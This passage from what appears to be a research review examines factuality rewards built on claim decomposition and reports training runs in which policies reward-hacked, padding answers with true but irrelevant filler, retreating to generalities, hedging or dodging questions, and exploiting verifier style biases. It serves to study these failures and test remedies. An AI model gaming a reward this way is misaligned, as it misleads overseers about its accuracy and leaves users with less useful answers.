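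### Statements that the decomposer leaves out

Some decomposers are designed to skip part of the response. VeriScore's keeps only verifiable claims, and the decomposer in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* first removes anything that evidence couldn't settle. Under that paper's instructions to annotators, "Tesla is very successful" is too vague to verify, unlike a specific figure for Tesla's revenue. Without such a filter, the verifier would also have to check opinions and advice. It would find no evidence for most of them and label them unsupported, and a policy trained on those labels would learn to stop giving advice.

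The risk is that a sentence can be an opinion or a piece of advice and still contain a factual statement. These invented sentences all suggest something false about Marrow:

| Type | Sentence | Possible list | False content that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Her years at the girls' school in Leith were her happiest. | (nothing) | She taught in Leith. |
| Advice | Visitors to Dundee should go and see her Kirkwood Medal. | (nothing) | She won the medal. |
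| Hedge | She may well have won the Kirkwood Medal. | (nothing) | She probably won the medal. |
| Presupposition | Winning the Kirkwood Medal did not make her rich. | Elspeth Marrow was not rich. | She won the medal. |

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. One sign of a presupposition is that it survives when the sentence is negated. "Winning the medal made her rich" and "Winning the medal did not make her rich" both imply that she won. A careful human would list the medal win as a claim in either case, and also for the sentence of advice, so a decomposer that leaves it out has wrongly dropped a claim. The prompt in *Distill and Align* tells the decomposer to keep the verifiable portion of a mixed sentence. A decomposer that followed this instruction perfectly would extract the claim about the medal, but one that judged the sentence as a whole would miss it.

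The same decomposer can also leave out ambiguous sentences. If it can't rewrite a sentence to stand on its own, it can return a note saying so, and it then has no clear claim to extract. Claimify, another extraction system, also treats disambiguation as a separate step. In "After the book came a lecture tour, and it won the Kirkwood Medal," it isn't clear whether the book or the tour won, so discarding the sentence is reasonable. But readers will still think that Marrow had something to do with the medal.

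The boundary between verifiable and unverifiable claims is also poorly defined. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works related to fact-checking and formal verification and found none that formally specifies how to turn a statement into a checkable claim. They point out that decontextualisation settles what a pronoun refers to, but not which population, period or quantity a claim covers. For example, if the decomposer replaces "her" with a name in "Many of her pupils became botanists", it is clear whose pupils are meant, but it is still hard to say what would refute the claim.

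In a worked example from *Distill and Align*, ChatGPT had written that Lina Medina married in 1970, "but little else is known about her current whereabouts or status". The decomposer kept the claim about the marriage and removed the rest as a statement about missing information. Removing such statements protects a writer who honestly admits not knowing something, but it equally protects one who excuses a thin answer by claiming that nothing is known, even when that claim is false.

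Hedging raises the same difficulty. If the policy is uncertain whether Marrow won the medal, "She may have won the Kirkwood Medal" is better for the reader than a flat assertion. But if the decomposer strips out the hedge and lists "Elspeth Marrow won the Kirkwood Medal," the hedged sentence gets the same score as the flat assertion, and the policy has no incentive to hedge. If the decomposer drops hedged sentences instead, the policy can hedge without penalty, but it can also include any falsehood without penalty by adding "may have."

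The second convention would also encourage too much hedging. Hedging a claim takes it off the list, which raises expected precision whenever the claim is less likely to be supported than the average claim in the response. If a biography has ten claims and nine are expected to be supported, hedging one that has an 80% chance of being right raises expected precision from 9/10 (0.900) to 8.2/9 (0.911). The average is now higher, so the next claim has to be more certain to be worth stating plainly. A policy that kept optimizing this way would eventually assert only its safest claims and hedge the rest. Chen and colleagues' penalty on short lists would slow this down.

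A hedge is honest if it matches the chance of being wrong. Most claims that a policy hedges with "probably" should turn out to be true, and a good share of those it hedges with "may" should turn out to be false. This can't be judged from a single response, so a filter that processes one sentence at a time can't distinguish an honest hedge from a convenient one.

If the decomposer drops a false claim, even a perfect verifier will miss it, because the verifier judges only the claims on the decomposer's list. The sentences about Marrow show that this is possible in principle. In the Medina case, a real decomposer dropped part of a sentence, but the model that wrote the text had not been trained to avoid the check, and the omission did no obvious harm.

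### Errors that the decomposer repairs

A decomposer is itself a language model with knowledge of the world, and it may write down what it knows instead of what the response states. Suppose the policy gets a date wrong:

> Elspeth Marrow published *Mosses of the Tay* in 1903.

A decomposer that happened to know the book could return:

- Elspeth Marrow published *Mosses of the Tay*.
- *Mosses of the Tay* appeared in 1908.

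The verifier correctly accepts both claims, although the response was wrong. The policy gets credit for information the decomposer supplied, and precision for the whole biography rises from 6/10 to 7/10.

*FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) found that decomposers add material from their own knowledge. FIZZ checks summaries of news articles by splitting them into atomic facts. One summary described a mass that had risen about 50 feet above sea level, and the decomposer's list included "The mass is a noun," which came from general knowledge. This example shows only that the decomposer went beyond the text, since it added a claim and did not repair one. *Distill and Align* reports a similar case, in which FActScore's decomposer listed "1942 is a year" and "July is a month" as facts from a biography of Harrison Ford. Such additions count as supported claims under factual precision, even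 though the text did not state them.

Yang and colleagues remove additions with an entailment filter. A model estimates how likely each sentence of the summary is to entail each extracted claim, contradict it or do neither. The filter keeps a claim only if entailment is the most likely of the three for at least one sentence. On a benchmark that combines summaries from two news sources, removing the filter lowered average balanced accuracy from 71.0% to 67.4%. The whole loss came from summaries of CNN articles, where accuracy fell from 72.6% to 64.7%. On XSum, a set of very short BBC summaries, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 70.0%, well within the margin of error.

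The effect would probably be smaller on a reward based on factual precision, which counts a stray addition as one claim among many. FIZZ gives a summary the score of its worst claim, so a single stray addition can lower the score of the whole summary to its own.

The filter also has an odd effect on repairs. If the response gives Marrow's birth year as 1871 and the decomposer writes 1874, the sentence contradicts the claim and the filter deletes it. But the original error doesn't return to the list, so the repair has turned into a drop. A softened claim fares even better, because being born in 1871 does entail being born in the 1870s. With a perfect filter and a perfect verifier, the results for the whole biography are:

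| Decomposer's claim about the birth year | Precision without the filter | Precision with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1871 (faithful to the response) | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Born in 1874 (repaired) | 7/10 = 0.70 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Born in the 1870s (softened) | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

Deleting unfaithful claims removes less than half of the benefit of a repair and none of the benefit of softening. To remove the rest, the pipeline would have to detect that no claim on the list covers the stated year and put the year back.

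Another approach is to tell the decomposer not to repair errors. The decomposition prompt in *FactReasoner* says that the paragraph may be factually incorrect and instructs the model not to alter its information even if it is. The prompt also discourages paraphrasing and says that the extracted statements may contradict one another. Marinescu and colleagues don't measure how often decomposers repair errors with or without these instructions, so it isn't clear how much the instructions help.

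Their next prompt, which handles decontextualisation, makes the kind of mistake that the first one forbids. One worked example is about an invented novelist whose latest book is *The Edge of Something*. The statement to rewrite is "It was praised for its thought-provoking themes", and the sample answer replaces "It" with *The Edge of Tomorrow*, which is close to the title of a well-known film. This may be only a slip, but Wanner and colleagues' comparison of prompts suggested that decomposers follow examples more closely than instructions, and this example teaches the model to replace an unfamiliar name with a familiar one.

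Repairs should be most likely when the decomposer knows more than the policy. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy and used a 70-billion-parameter model to extract its claims, so this gap has existed in practice. It would matter most for famous people and events, because larger models also know little about obscure ones.

A policy could also exploit the decomposer by being vague. If it wrote "Her best-known book appeared in 1908", a decomposer required to name things explicitly might fill in the title from its own knowledge, and the policy would get credit for a supported claim about a book it never named. This is speculation, because neither Yang and colleagues nor Marinescu and colleagues trained a policy against their decomposers, and neither group reports a decomposer correcting a factual error in a model's response.

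The decomposer's rewording can also lower the policy's score for a true passage. In the Harrison Ford example, the biography correctly described his parents as the former radio actress Dorothy and the advertising executive John William Ford. VeriScore's decomposer extracted the claim that Ford's father was a former radio actress named Dorothy, and the pipeline marked the passage as unsupported. Training on that score could teach a policy to describe each parent in a separate sentence.

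## What have training runs shown policies learning?

So far, the evidence on hiding, repairing and padding claims has come almost entirely from models that weren't trained on a claim-based score. Four studies have trained policies on such scores, and the clearest pattern in their results is that the policies drifted towards statements that are true but general or irrelevant.

### Precision, detail and relevance

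Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages, using 7,000 questions that a Llama 4 model wrote to resemble real users' requests and require factual knowledge. In the first stage, the starting model wrote ten responses to each of 3,000 questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise response to each. In the second, they used the other 4,000 questions for GRPO and compared several combinations of rewards for precision, detail and relevance.

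They then evaluated each policy on six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the starting model's, so 50% means no change in overall quality. All figures are averages over the six sets, which is why precision does not equal the ratio of the two claim counts.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
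| Starting model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

After training on precision alone, the policy's answers contained more supported claims than the starting model's and less than half as many unsupported ones. But GPT-4o chose the policy's answers only 43.5% of the time, and Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding the detail term raised precision and the number of supported claims further, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Looking more closely at the answers, the researchers found that general, less pertinent statements had inflated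 both precision and the number of supported claims.

The claim counts fit that explanation. Compared with the precision-only policy, the policy with the detail term wrote 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones, so about 95% of the net addition was supported, as one would expect of safe generalities. With the relevance term in place, so that irrelevance lowered the reward, adding the same detail term brought 3.8 more supported claims and 2.0 more unsupported ones. About 66% of that addition was supported, which made the extra claims about as error-prone as the rest of the answer.

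At λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward through the detail term. The same change in the average counts adds about 0.04 to the precision term, because nearly all the extra claims were supported. Such a large effect from such a small detail term is a little surprising, and the table has no error bars, so some of the difference between the two runs may be chance.

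The relevance term had almost no effect on the claim counts. The policies with and without it differ by one supported claim and 0.7 unsupported claims per answer, but their win rates, as judged by GPT-4o, differ by 11 points. The policy with the lower win rate has slightly higher factual precision.

The win rate is an imperfect measure of relevance because GPT-4o compared whole answers and could have preferred one for its style or completeness. The relevance term also trains the policy on something close to this test. Chen and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation of the answers as a limitation.

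### Do answers get shorter?

In Chen and colleagues' ablation, the policy trained only for factual precision stated 6.5 more supported claims per answer than the starting model, although its total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40. This differs from their introduction, where they warn that a policy trained only on factuality learns to write much shorter and less detailed answers, because one correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty.

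The increase during reinforcement learning was probably even larger. Fine-tuning had cut the average to 17.5 supported claims, so if the precision-only run started from the fine-tuned model, as the main run did, GRPO raised the average from 17.5 to 30.0.

Chen and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The T + 1 in their precision term strongly discourages only extremely short answers. The warning may describe earlier experiments with a different set-up. A fall in length isn't a reliable sign of reward hacking under this reward, because the policies with the lowest win rates in the ablation didn't state fewer facts.

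One early experiment produced an answer that was long, accurate and almost useless. Asked who Leon Wildes is, the model wrote that he is an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and offered information about immigration law instead, followed by a long series of correct facts on the subject. The answer scored highly without depending on any decomposition error, since a careful human would also list those facts as claims.

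The same thing may have happened on a larger scale in the main results, even with the relevance term. One of the six question sets, Factory-Hard, consists of questions chosen because leading models answer them badly. These are the results for that set and for biographies:

| Model | Biographies: precision | Supported claims | Factory-Hard: precision | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 25.9% | 10.3 | 22.2% | 7.8 |
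| The same model after SFT and GRPO | 47.1% | 14.8 | 54.8% | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 39.8% | 24.0 | 22.3% | 10.9 |

On biographies, the trained model is more precise than the much larger DeepSeek-V3 but states fewer correct facts, as one would expect from a small model that has learned to leave out claims it is likely to get wrong. On Factory-Hard, it is more precise and also states almost twice as many correct facts. Training on its own answers can't have taught it that many obscure facts, so much of the gain probably comes from easier, more general claims. This is an inference from the averages, since Chen and colleagues don't analyse the Factory-Hard answers separately. The model's win rate on Factory-Hard was 47.1%, the lowest of the six sets.

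Training and evaluation used different models, a precaution against a policy that exploits one particular decomposer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted and verified the claims during training, while evaluation used VeriScore's original Mistral-based extractor and Llama 3-based verifier. If the policy had mainly learned to trigger mistakes peculiar to the training extractor, much of the gain should have disappeared in evaluation. It didn't, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the 23-point improvement. But both extractors follow VeriScore's rules, and both would correctly list a true filler claim about immigration law. Changing the extractor therefore doesn't rule out gains from filler, and does little to rule out gains from mistakes that both extractors make.

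### Training without a claim list

If claim lists cause the drift towards generalities, a reward that doesn't use a claim list should avoid that drift. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. (This group is led by a different Chen.) For each prompt, they saved as many as ten web pages before training. During training, a verifier reads the prompt, the whole response and the eight most relevant passages from those pages. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds a contradiction between the response and the passages, and 1 otherwise.

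They trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with this reward, and trained the same models with a VeriScore reward for comparison. Qwen3-32B acted as the verifier for both rewards and also extracted the claims for VeriScore. Under the extraction prompt, the model should extract as many fine-grained claims as possible, copy them exactly even when they look wrong, and generally include the factual content of hedged statements. If the extractor followed these instructions, the policy gained little from hedging or from having its errors corrected.

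For the evaluation, GPT-4.1 extracted claims from the policies' answers and GPT-4.1-mini verified them. The hallucination rate is one minus factual precision. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks use a language model to judge the quality of answers to general requests, and higher scores are better.

| Model and measure | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, hallucination rate, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
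| Qwen3-8B, hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, hallucination rate, biographies | 81.9% | 61.1% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | 50.5% | 32.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 11.7 | 12.5 |

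Averaged over the two question sets, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with Binary RAR and to 40.6% with VeriScore. Almost all of the 3.1-point gap between the two methods comes from the biographies. The policies differed more in answer quality. The VeriScore policy lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, while the Binary RAR policy lost less than one.

Chen, Asai and colleagues interpret the loss as reward hacking. They say a policy can exploit VeriScore by adding correct but irrelevant information, or by replacing informative details with high-level statements that are trivially true. In their example, the Binary RAR policy gives detailed, structured guidance, while the VeriScore policy gives a more superficial answer. They don't count how often either exploit occurs, but their description closely matches what the other group found in its precision-only and detail runs.

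The two Qwen3-8B policies trained for different lengths of time, because the researchers stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps, instead of the 2,000 used for most runs, to limit the damage to other abilities. The comparison therefore probably understates both how much VeriScore can reduce the hallucination rate and how much it lowers quality. Qwen3-4B lost only 3.3 points on AlpacaEval with the same reward, so training on claim lists doesn't always cause a large drop in quality.

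The VeriScore run may not represent the best version of that reward, since its description doesn't mention a relevance term. If it had none, the fair comparison in the other group's ablation is the precision-only policy, which also lost quality, not the policy with the relevance term, which improved.

Binary RAR made answers shorter. The number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the policy dropped were wrong. Filler would have raised the number of correct claims, which makes it hard to explain this result by filler.

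### Is the claim list to blame?

Unlike VeriScore, Binary RAR has no claim list, gives an all-or-nothing reward, and looks for contradictions instead of support. Because these differences occur together, Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three rewards in between. They plot the results without giving exact figures in the text, but describe what went wrong with each reward.

| Reward | Claim list? | How the score works | Reported result |
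|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | yes | share of claims supported | irrelevant or trivially true statements |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | yes | share of claims not contradicted | less relevant but correct statements |
| Binary VeriScore | yes | VeriScore converted to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 | still sensitive to style, lower answer quality |
| Rating-based RAR | no | verifier's rating of the whole response, 0 to 10 | policy exploits the verifier's bias towards certain styles |
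| Binary RAR | no | 1 if no contradiction, otherwise 0 | answer quality largely preserved |

The policy also learned to exploit the rating-based reward, which doesn't extract any claims. Decomposition therefore can't be the only cause of reward hacking in these runs.

But the result doesn't rule out the claim list as a source of exploitable errors either, because the policy may have exploited the rating in a different way. The verifier is prompted to rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence that the response contains no factual error. A response with one clear contradiction should get 3 or 4 however many true sentences surround it, so padding shouldn't help unless it makes the verifier miss the contradiction. The researchers mention a bias towards certain styles but don't say which ones. The run shows that a policy can exploit a graded verdict on the whole text, but not whether this policy drifted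 towards generalities or something else.

The binary version of VeriScore is a weak test of whether an all-or-nothing reward would solve the problem, because its threshold of 0.5 lets a response pass when half of its claims are unsupported. The Marrow biography, with six of its ten claims supported, would get the full reward. A worse biography, with four of ten supported, could reach the threshold by adding two true filler claims, for a score of 6/12. The policy has no incentive to pad a response that already passes, but it has a very strong incentive to pad one just below the threshold. A stricter test would require every extracted claim to be supported, and none of the three intermediate rewards does that.

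Counting contradicted claims instead of supported ones still rewards padding, because the score is still an average that true filler can raise. As one would expect, the reported result was more statements that were correct but less relevant.

These runs suggest that averaging over claims is at least as much to blame as mistakes in extracting them.

With binary RAR, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which are unlikely to contradict anything, when GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model was weak. With a stronger penalty, its answers stayed informative. The weak setting in this test, 0.001, is also the one the researchers list for their main Qwen3-8B run, in which quality held up. They may have run the test on Qwen3-4B, whose main run used the stronger setting of 0.003.

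### Filler claims in an independent reproduction

The evidence so far that policies produce irrelevant statements comes from win rates and the researchers' own reading of answers. Amatya and colleagues counted these statements directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published factuality methods, including Chen and colleagues' reward, and scored all the policies with VeriScore on 490 biographies and 248 general questions from Alpaca-Fact. They then had a language model judge whether each extracted claim was relevant to the prompt, and called supported but irrelevant claims "filler".

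For each method that answers at length, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies (about two fifths) contained filler claims. The fifth method, FAITH, answers in a few words, and only one of its biographies contained filler. The reward also rose with the number of filler claims in a response, as the formula for padding predicts, so nothing else in the reward cancelled the benefit of adding filler.

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the policy said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. It got 0.93 from the precision term. A Marrow biography with eight supported claims out of ten would get only 0.73, or 0.83 if it also won the relevance comparison. The policy answered a request about a humorist called Shaolin with facts about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it suggested that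 the user might mean the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, described her instead, and scored 0.67.

These examples come from a first run that mistakenly left out the relevance term. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the run with the term included, the reward still rose with the number of filler claims, and the scores on long answers changed by less than two points. The judge preferred the policy's answer in about a third of cases, so the relevance term added only about 0.03 to the average reward.

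However, the study doesn't show that training taught the policy to write filler. The untrained model writes it too:

| Policy | Biographies: supported claims | Of these, irrelevant | Alpaca-Fact: supported claims | Of these, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 1.4 (12%) | 19.9 | 4.0 (20%) |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.9 (8%) | 18.2 | 3.7 (20%) |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 1.3 (11%) | 18.1 | 3.7 (20%) |
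| KnowRL | 11.3 | 1.3 (12%) | 20.8 | 3.9 (19%) |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 10.1 | 1.1 (11%) | 17.6 | 4.4 (25%) |

FLAME and FactAlign learn from responses scored before each round of training, and KnowRL uses GRPO with a reward designed for short questions. On biographies, none of the trained policies has a larger share of irrelevant claims than the untrained model. The policy trained on Chen and colleagues' reward produced filler in 36% of its biographies, the lowest rate of the four methods. On Alpaca-Fact, that policy has the largest share of irrelevant claims, 25% compared with 20% for the untrained model, but the study doesn't report a test of that difference.

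The policy had little opportunity to learn. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, but the number of supported claims fell on both, whereas the original training had raised it. The researchers say that their run tests the method at a tenth of its training budget, not as published.

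The relevance labels are also uncertain. Two of the researchers independently checked 300 claims without seeing the model's labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels. The counts of filler claims are therefore an upper bound, and the true figures could be much lower.

There are two studies of this reward. Chen and colleagues trained for long enough to change the policy's behaviour but didn't count irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues counted them, but training had barely changed their policy. Together, the studies make it quite likely that longer training on precision increases the amount of filler, though no published count shows this.

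### A second retraining

*Only Say What You Know* compares its own method with two baselines, the VeriScore reward and Binary RAR. The comparison covers five models and five question sets, and GPT-5 extracts and verifies the claims. The table shows average precision and VeriScore's recall as percentages.

| Model | Precision, untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Recall, untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
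|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

These results conflict with the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's average precision by 23 points, but in this study it did not change. Chen, Asai and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on biographies by 24 points with VeriScore and 30 with Binary RAR. Here, precision on biographies fell by about one point with either reward.

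The two rewards also produce almost identical results here, although Chen, Asai and colleagues had found a clear difference between them. If Binary RAR had removed mostly false claims, precision should have risen sharply. It rose by 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B and by about one point for Qwen3-14B, and fell slightly for the other three models.

The Llama models instead gained 10 to 13 points of recall with no gain in precision. On Factory, Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4% with the VeriScore reward, while its precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. The policy wrote more supported claims and more unsupported ones. The extra supported claims could be real detail, filler or a mixture, because recall counts every supported claim whether or not it answers the question. The study doesn't measure relevance for these policies, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the drift towards generalities.

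Differences in set-up may explain much of the disagreement. The paper gives the formula for the VeriScore reward but not the weights of the detail and relevance terms, and those weights made a large difference in the original ablation. It also used a different claim extractor and verifier, and the untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.9%, compared with 45.0% in the original study. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, which applies equally to the VeriScore runs in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Still, two attempted reproductions, one with far less training and one with unknown weights, did not find the large published gains in precision.

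### Merging, dropping and restatement

The exploits in these four studies all involve claims that a careful human would also extract. None of the studies isolates the effect of merging, dropping or restating claims. Doing so would require measuring how often the decomposer made each error, or how often the policy repeated a claim, before and after training on the reward. The studies report precision, claim counts and answer quality, and a policy could change any of these through better facts, filler or decomposition errors.

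Amatya and colleagues give a few examples of decomposition errors in answers from trained policies. One answer about the singer Mindy Smith listed her releases. VeriScore's decomposer extracted bare song titles such as "Come to Jesus" as claims, and the verifier labelled them supported. A policy that wrote more lists of titles would get credit for a supported claim for each title. In the human check of 300 extracted claims, both researchers judged that 24 were not claims, so such cases aren't rare, although the sample wasn't random.

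Another answer yielded two claims that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, differing only in the article before "community". VeriScore counted both as supported. The example shows that the pipeline can reward the same fact twice in a trained policy's answer, but not that training made such duplicates more common. It also isn't clear whether the policy or the decomposer repeated the claim.

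Claim lists also vary by chance. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, fewer than half got identical lists both times. This variation doesn't favour any style, but it means researchers have to average over many responses to detect a small, systematic advantage for one style.

However, the closest thing to a measurement of repetition during training shows a decrease. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model, Gemma 2B, with FactAlign, which uses SAFE's claim-based score to decide which responses are good examples. The share of responses containing a sentence that appeared at least three times fell from 33% before training to 19% after three rounds. Average response length fell from 705 to 593 words.

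This is only weak evidence against learned restatement. The count covers repeated sentences and would miss a fact restated in new words. FactAlign also gives a policy fewer chances to discover a new style than GRPO does. The model's SAFE score fell from 0.428 to 0.401, so this run doesn't show what a policy does when it raises the score.

The number of extracted claims per 100 words in that run did rise, from 7.7 to 10.0, as a claim-based score might encourage. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. The model may have packed more information into each sentence, or it may have learned to write sentences that the decomposer splits into more claims. Either would raise the claim count, so the count alone can't show which happened.

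## How can one tell favourable decomposition from better facts?

Factual precision can rise during training because the policy's facts improve, because the claim lists become more favourable to the policy, or for both reasons. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one part of the scoring, or one feature of the text, and holding everything else fixed.

### Human claim lists before and after training

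The most direct test replaces the decomposer with people. Researchers collect answers from the starting policy and the trained policy to prompts held out of training. People then write a reference decomposition of every answer under one convention, without knowing which policy wrote it. They check every claim on both their own lists and the decomposer's. If their verdicts are correct, the difference in precision between the two sets of lists is the error due to the decomposer.

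Here is an invented result for 100 answers from each policy:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision with the machine's lists | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Precision with human lists | 0.58 | 0.63 | +0.05 |
| Decomposer's share | +0.02 | +0.12 | +0.10 |

Two thirds of the apparent improvement comes from the decomposer. The "before" column is needed because a reader using only the final scores would attribute 0.12 to the decomposer, including an error of 0.02 that was already present.

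The comparison also needs a large enough sample. If the decomposer's share varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.15, 100 answers from each policy give a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.14 around an estimated change of 0.10. Twenty from each would give 0.01 to 0.19, which is nearly useless. But 200 answers, each with two lists of ten claims, means 4,000 claims to check. Running the pipeline's own verifier on both lists, as Kartáč and colleagues did with their corrected lists, takes less work, but the result then includes any verifier errors that the new lists cause or remove.

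The remaining 0.05 gain in precision may not come from better facts, because a careful person also lists filler claims. Suppose the human lists average 5.8 supported claims out of 10 before training. If the trained policy kept every fact and every error and added 1.35 true filler claims per answer, precision would still rise from 0.58 to 0.63. The people writing the lists therefore need to mark which claims help answer the prompt.

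### Rescoring with a second decomposer

An easier version of the test keeps the saved answers and the verifier but changes the decomposer. *MedScore* (2025) compared its own decomposer with those of FActScore and VeriScore this way, on finished medical answers. It used the same verification methods for all three, because VeriScore's usual Google search would have made the comparison unfair. To test the effect of training, one would score answers from before and after training with each decomposer and compare how much the scores rise.

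Scores from the two decomposers can differ even when the policy has not exploited decomposition errors. In *DnDScore* (2024), rewriting extracted claims to stand on their own raised FActScore by almost 13% without changing the number of claims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* found that a verifier's accuracy depends on claim size, so the verifier may also be more accurate on one decomposer's claims than on the other's. If the two scores rise by different amounts, that is a reason to read the claim lists, but it doesn't prove exploitation.

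If the two rises agree, the evidence is even weaker, because the decomposers may share errors. In the invented example, suppose the second decomposer makes four fifths of the same favourable errors. Its precision then rises by 0.13, with 0.05 from better facts and 0.08 from shared errors. Comparing the two rises would attribute only 0.02 of the first decomposer's rise to favourable errors, when the true figure is 0.10. The separate extractor that Chen and colleagues used for evaluation has this limitation.

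Two decomposers with similar prompts are likely to share errors because they follow similar examples and rules. If both skip opinions, both may skip "Her years at the girls' school in Leith were her happiest" and miss the false claim that she spent years at a girls' school in Leith. Models from one family also have similar training, so they may misread the same constructions even with different prompts.

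Research on models as judges suggests that the problem is serious. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider or family, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. Combining judges from different families helps only partly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated that together they provided as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and specialised decision models.

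Quite a modest correlation is enough. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for $n$ equally correlated measurements gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

which matches their estimate of about 3.5 independent judges.

These studies measured verdicts, and two decomposers could be more or less alike than two judges. An average correlation could also mislead, because a trained policy may write mostly constructions that its decomposer gets wrong, and only the second decomposer's errors on those constructions matter. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. For decomposers, that would mean comparing both decomposers' claim lists with lists written by people for a few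 dozen of the trained policy's answers before relying on the second decomposer.

### The same facts in several styles

Researchers can also test a reward before any training. They take a fixed set of facts, such as Marrow's six true claims and four false ones, and write them up in several styles, such as plain sentences, sentences with subordinate clauses, and a list. People confirm that every version makes the same claims. The pipeline then scores each version several times, to average out chance differences in the claims it extracts. Any consistent difference between the versions' scores comes from style.

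Correcting one of Marrow's false claims raises precision from 0.60 to 0.70. If moving two false claims into subordinate clauses raises it from 0.60 to 0.75, the reward increases more for that change of style than for the correction.

This method finds exploitable constructions, but only those that somebody thought to try, and it can't show whether a policy has adopted one. To test that, researchers could rewrite the trained policy's answers in plain sentences that make the same claims. If the reward falls, part of it came from the policy's style. If a model does the rewriting, it may change a fact by accident, so people still need to check the rewritten answers.

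Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, built an early test of this kind for metrics that compare a summary with its source document. They paired summaries containing errors with minimally corrected versions, and had GPT-4 paraphrase or simplify the summaries without changing the facts. A good metric's score should rise after the correction and barely change after the rewording. Scores from SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore changed too much after harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more after superficial edits than after real corrections.

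They then tried phrases with no factual content. Word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries included "the document" and "document discusses", which they joined into "the document discusses". Adding such phrases to the end of a summary raised its SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scores by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction. In one example, which they describe as cherry-picked, the MiniCheck score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

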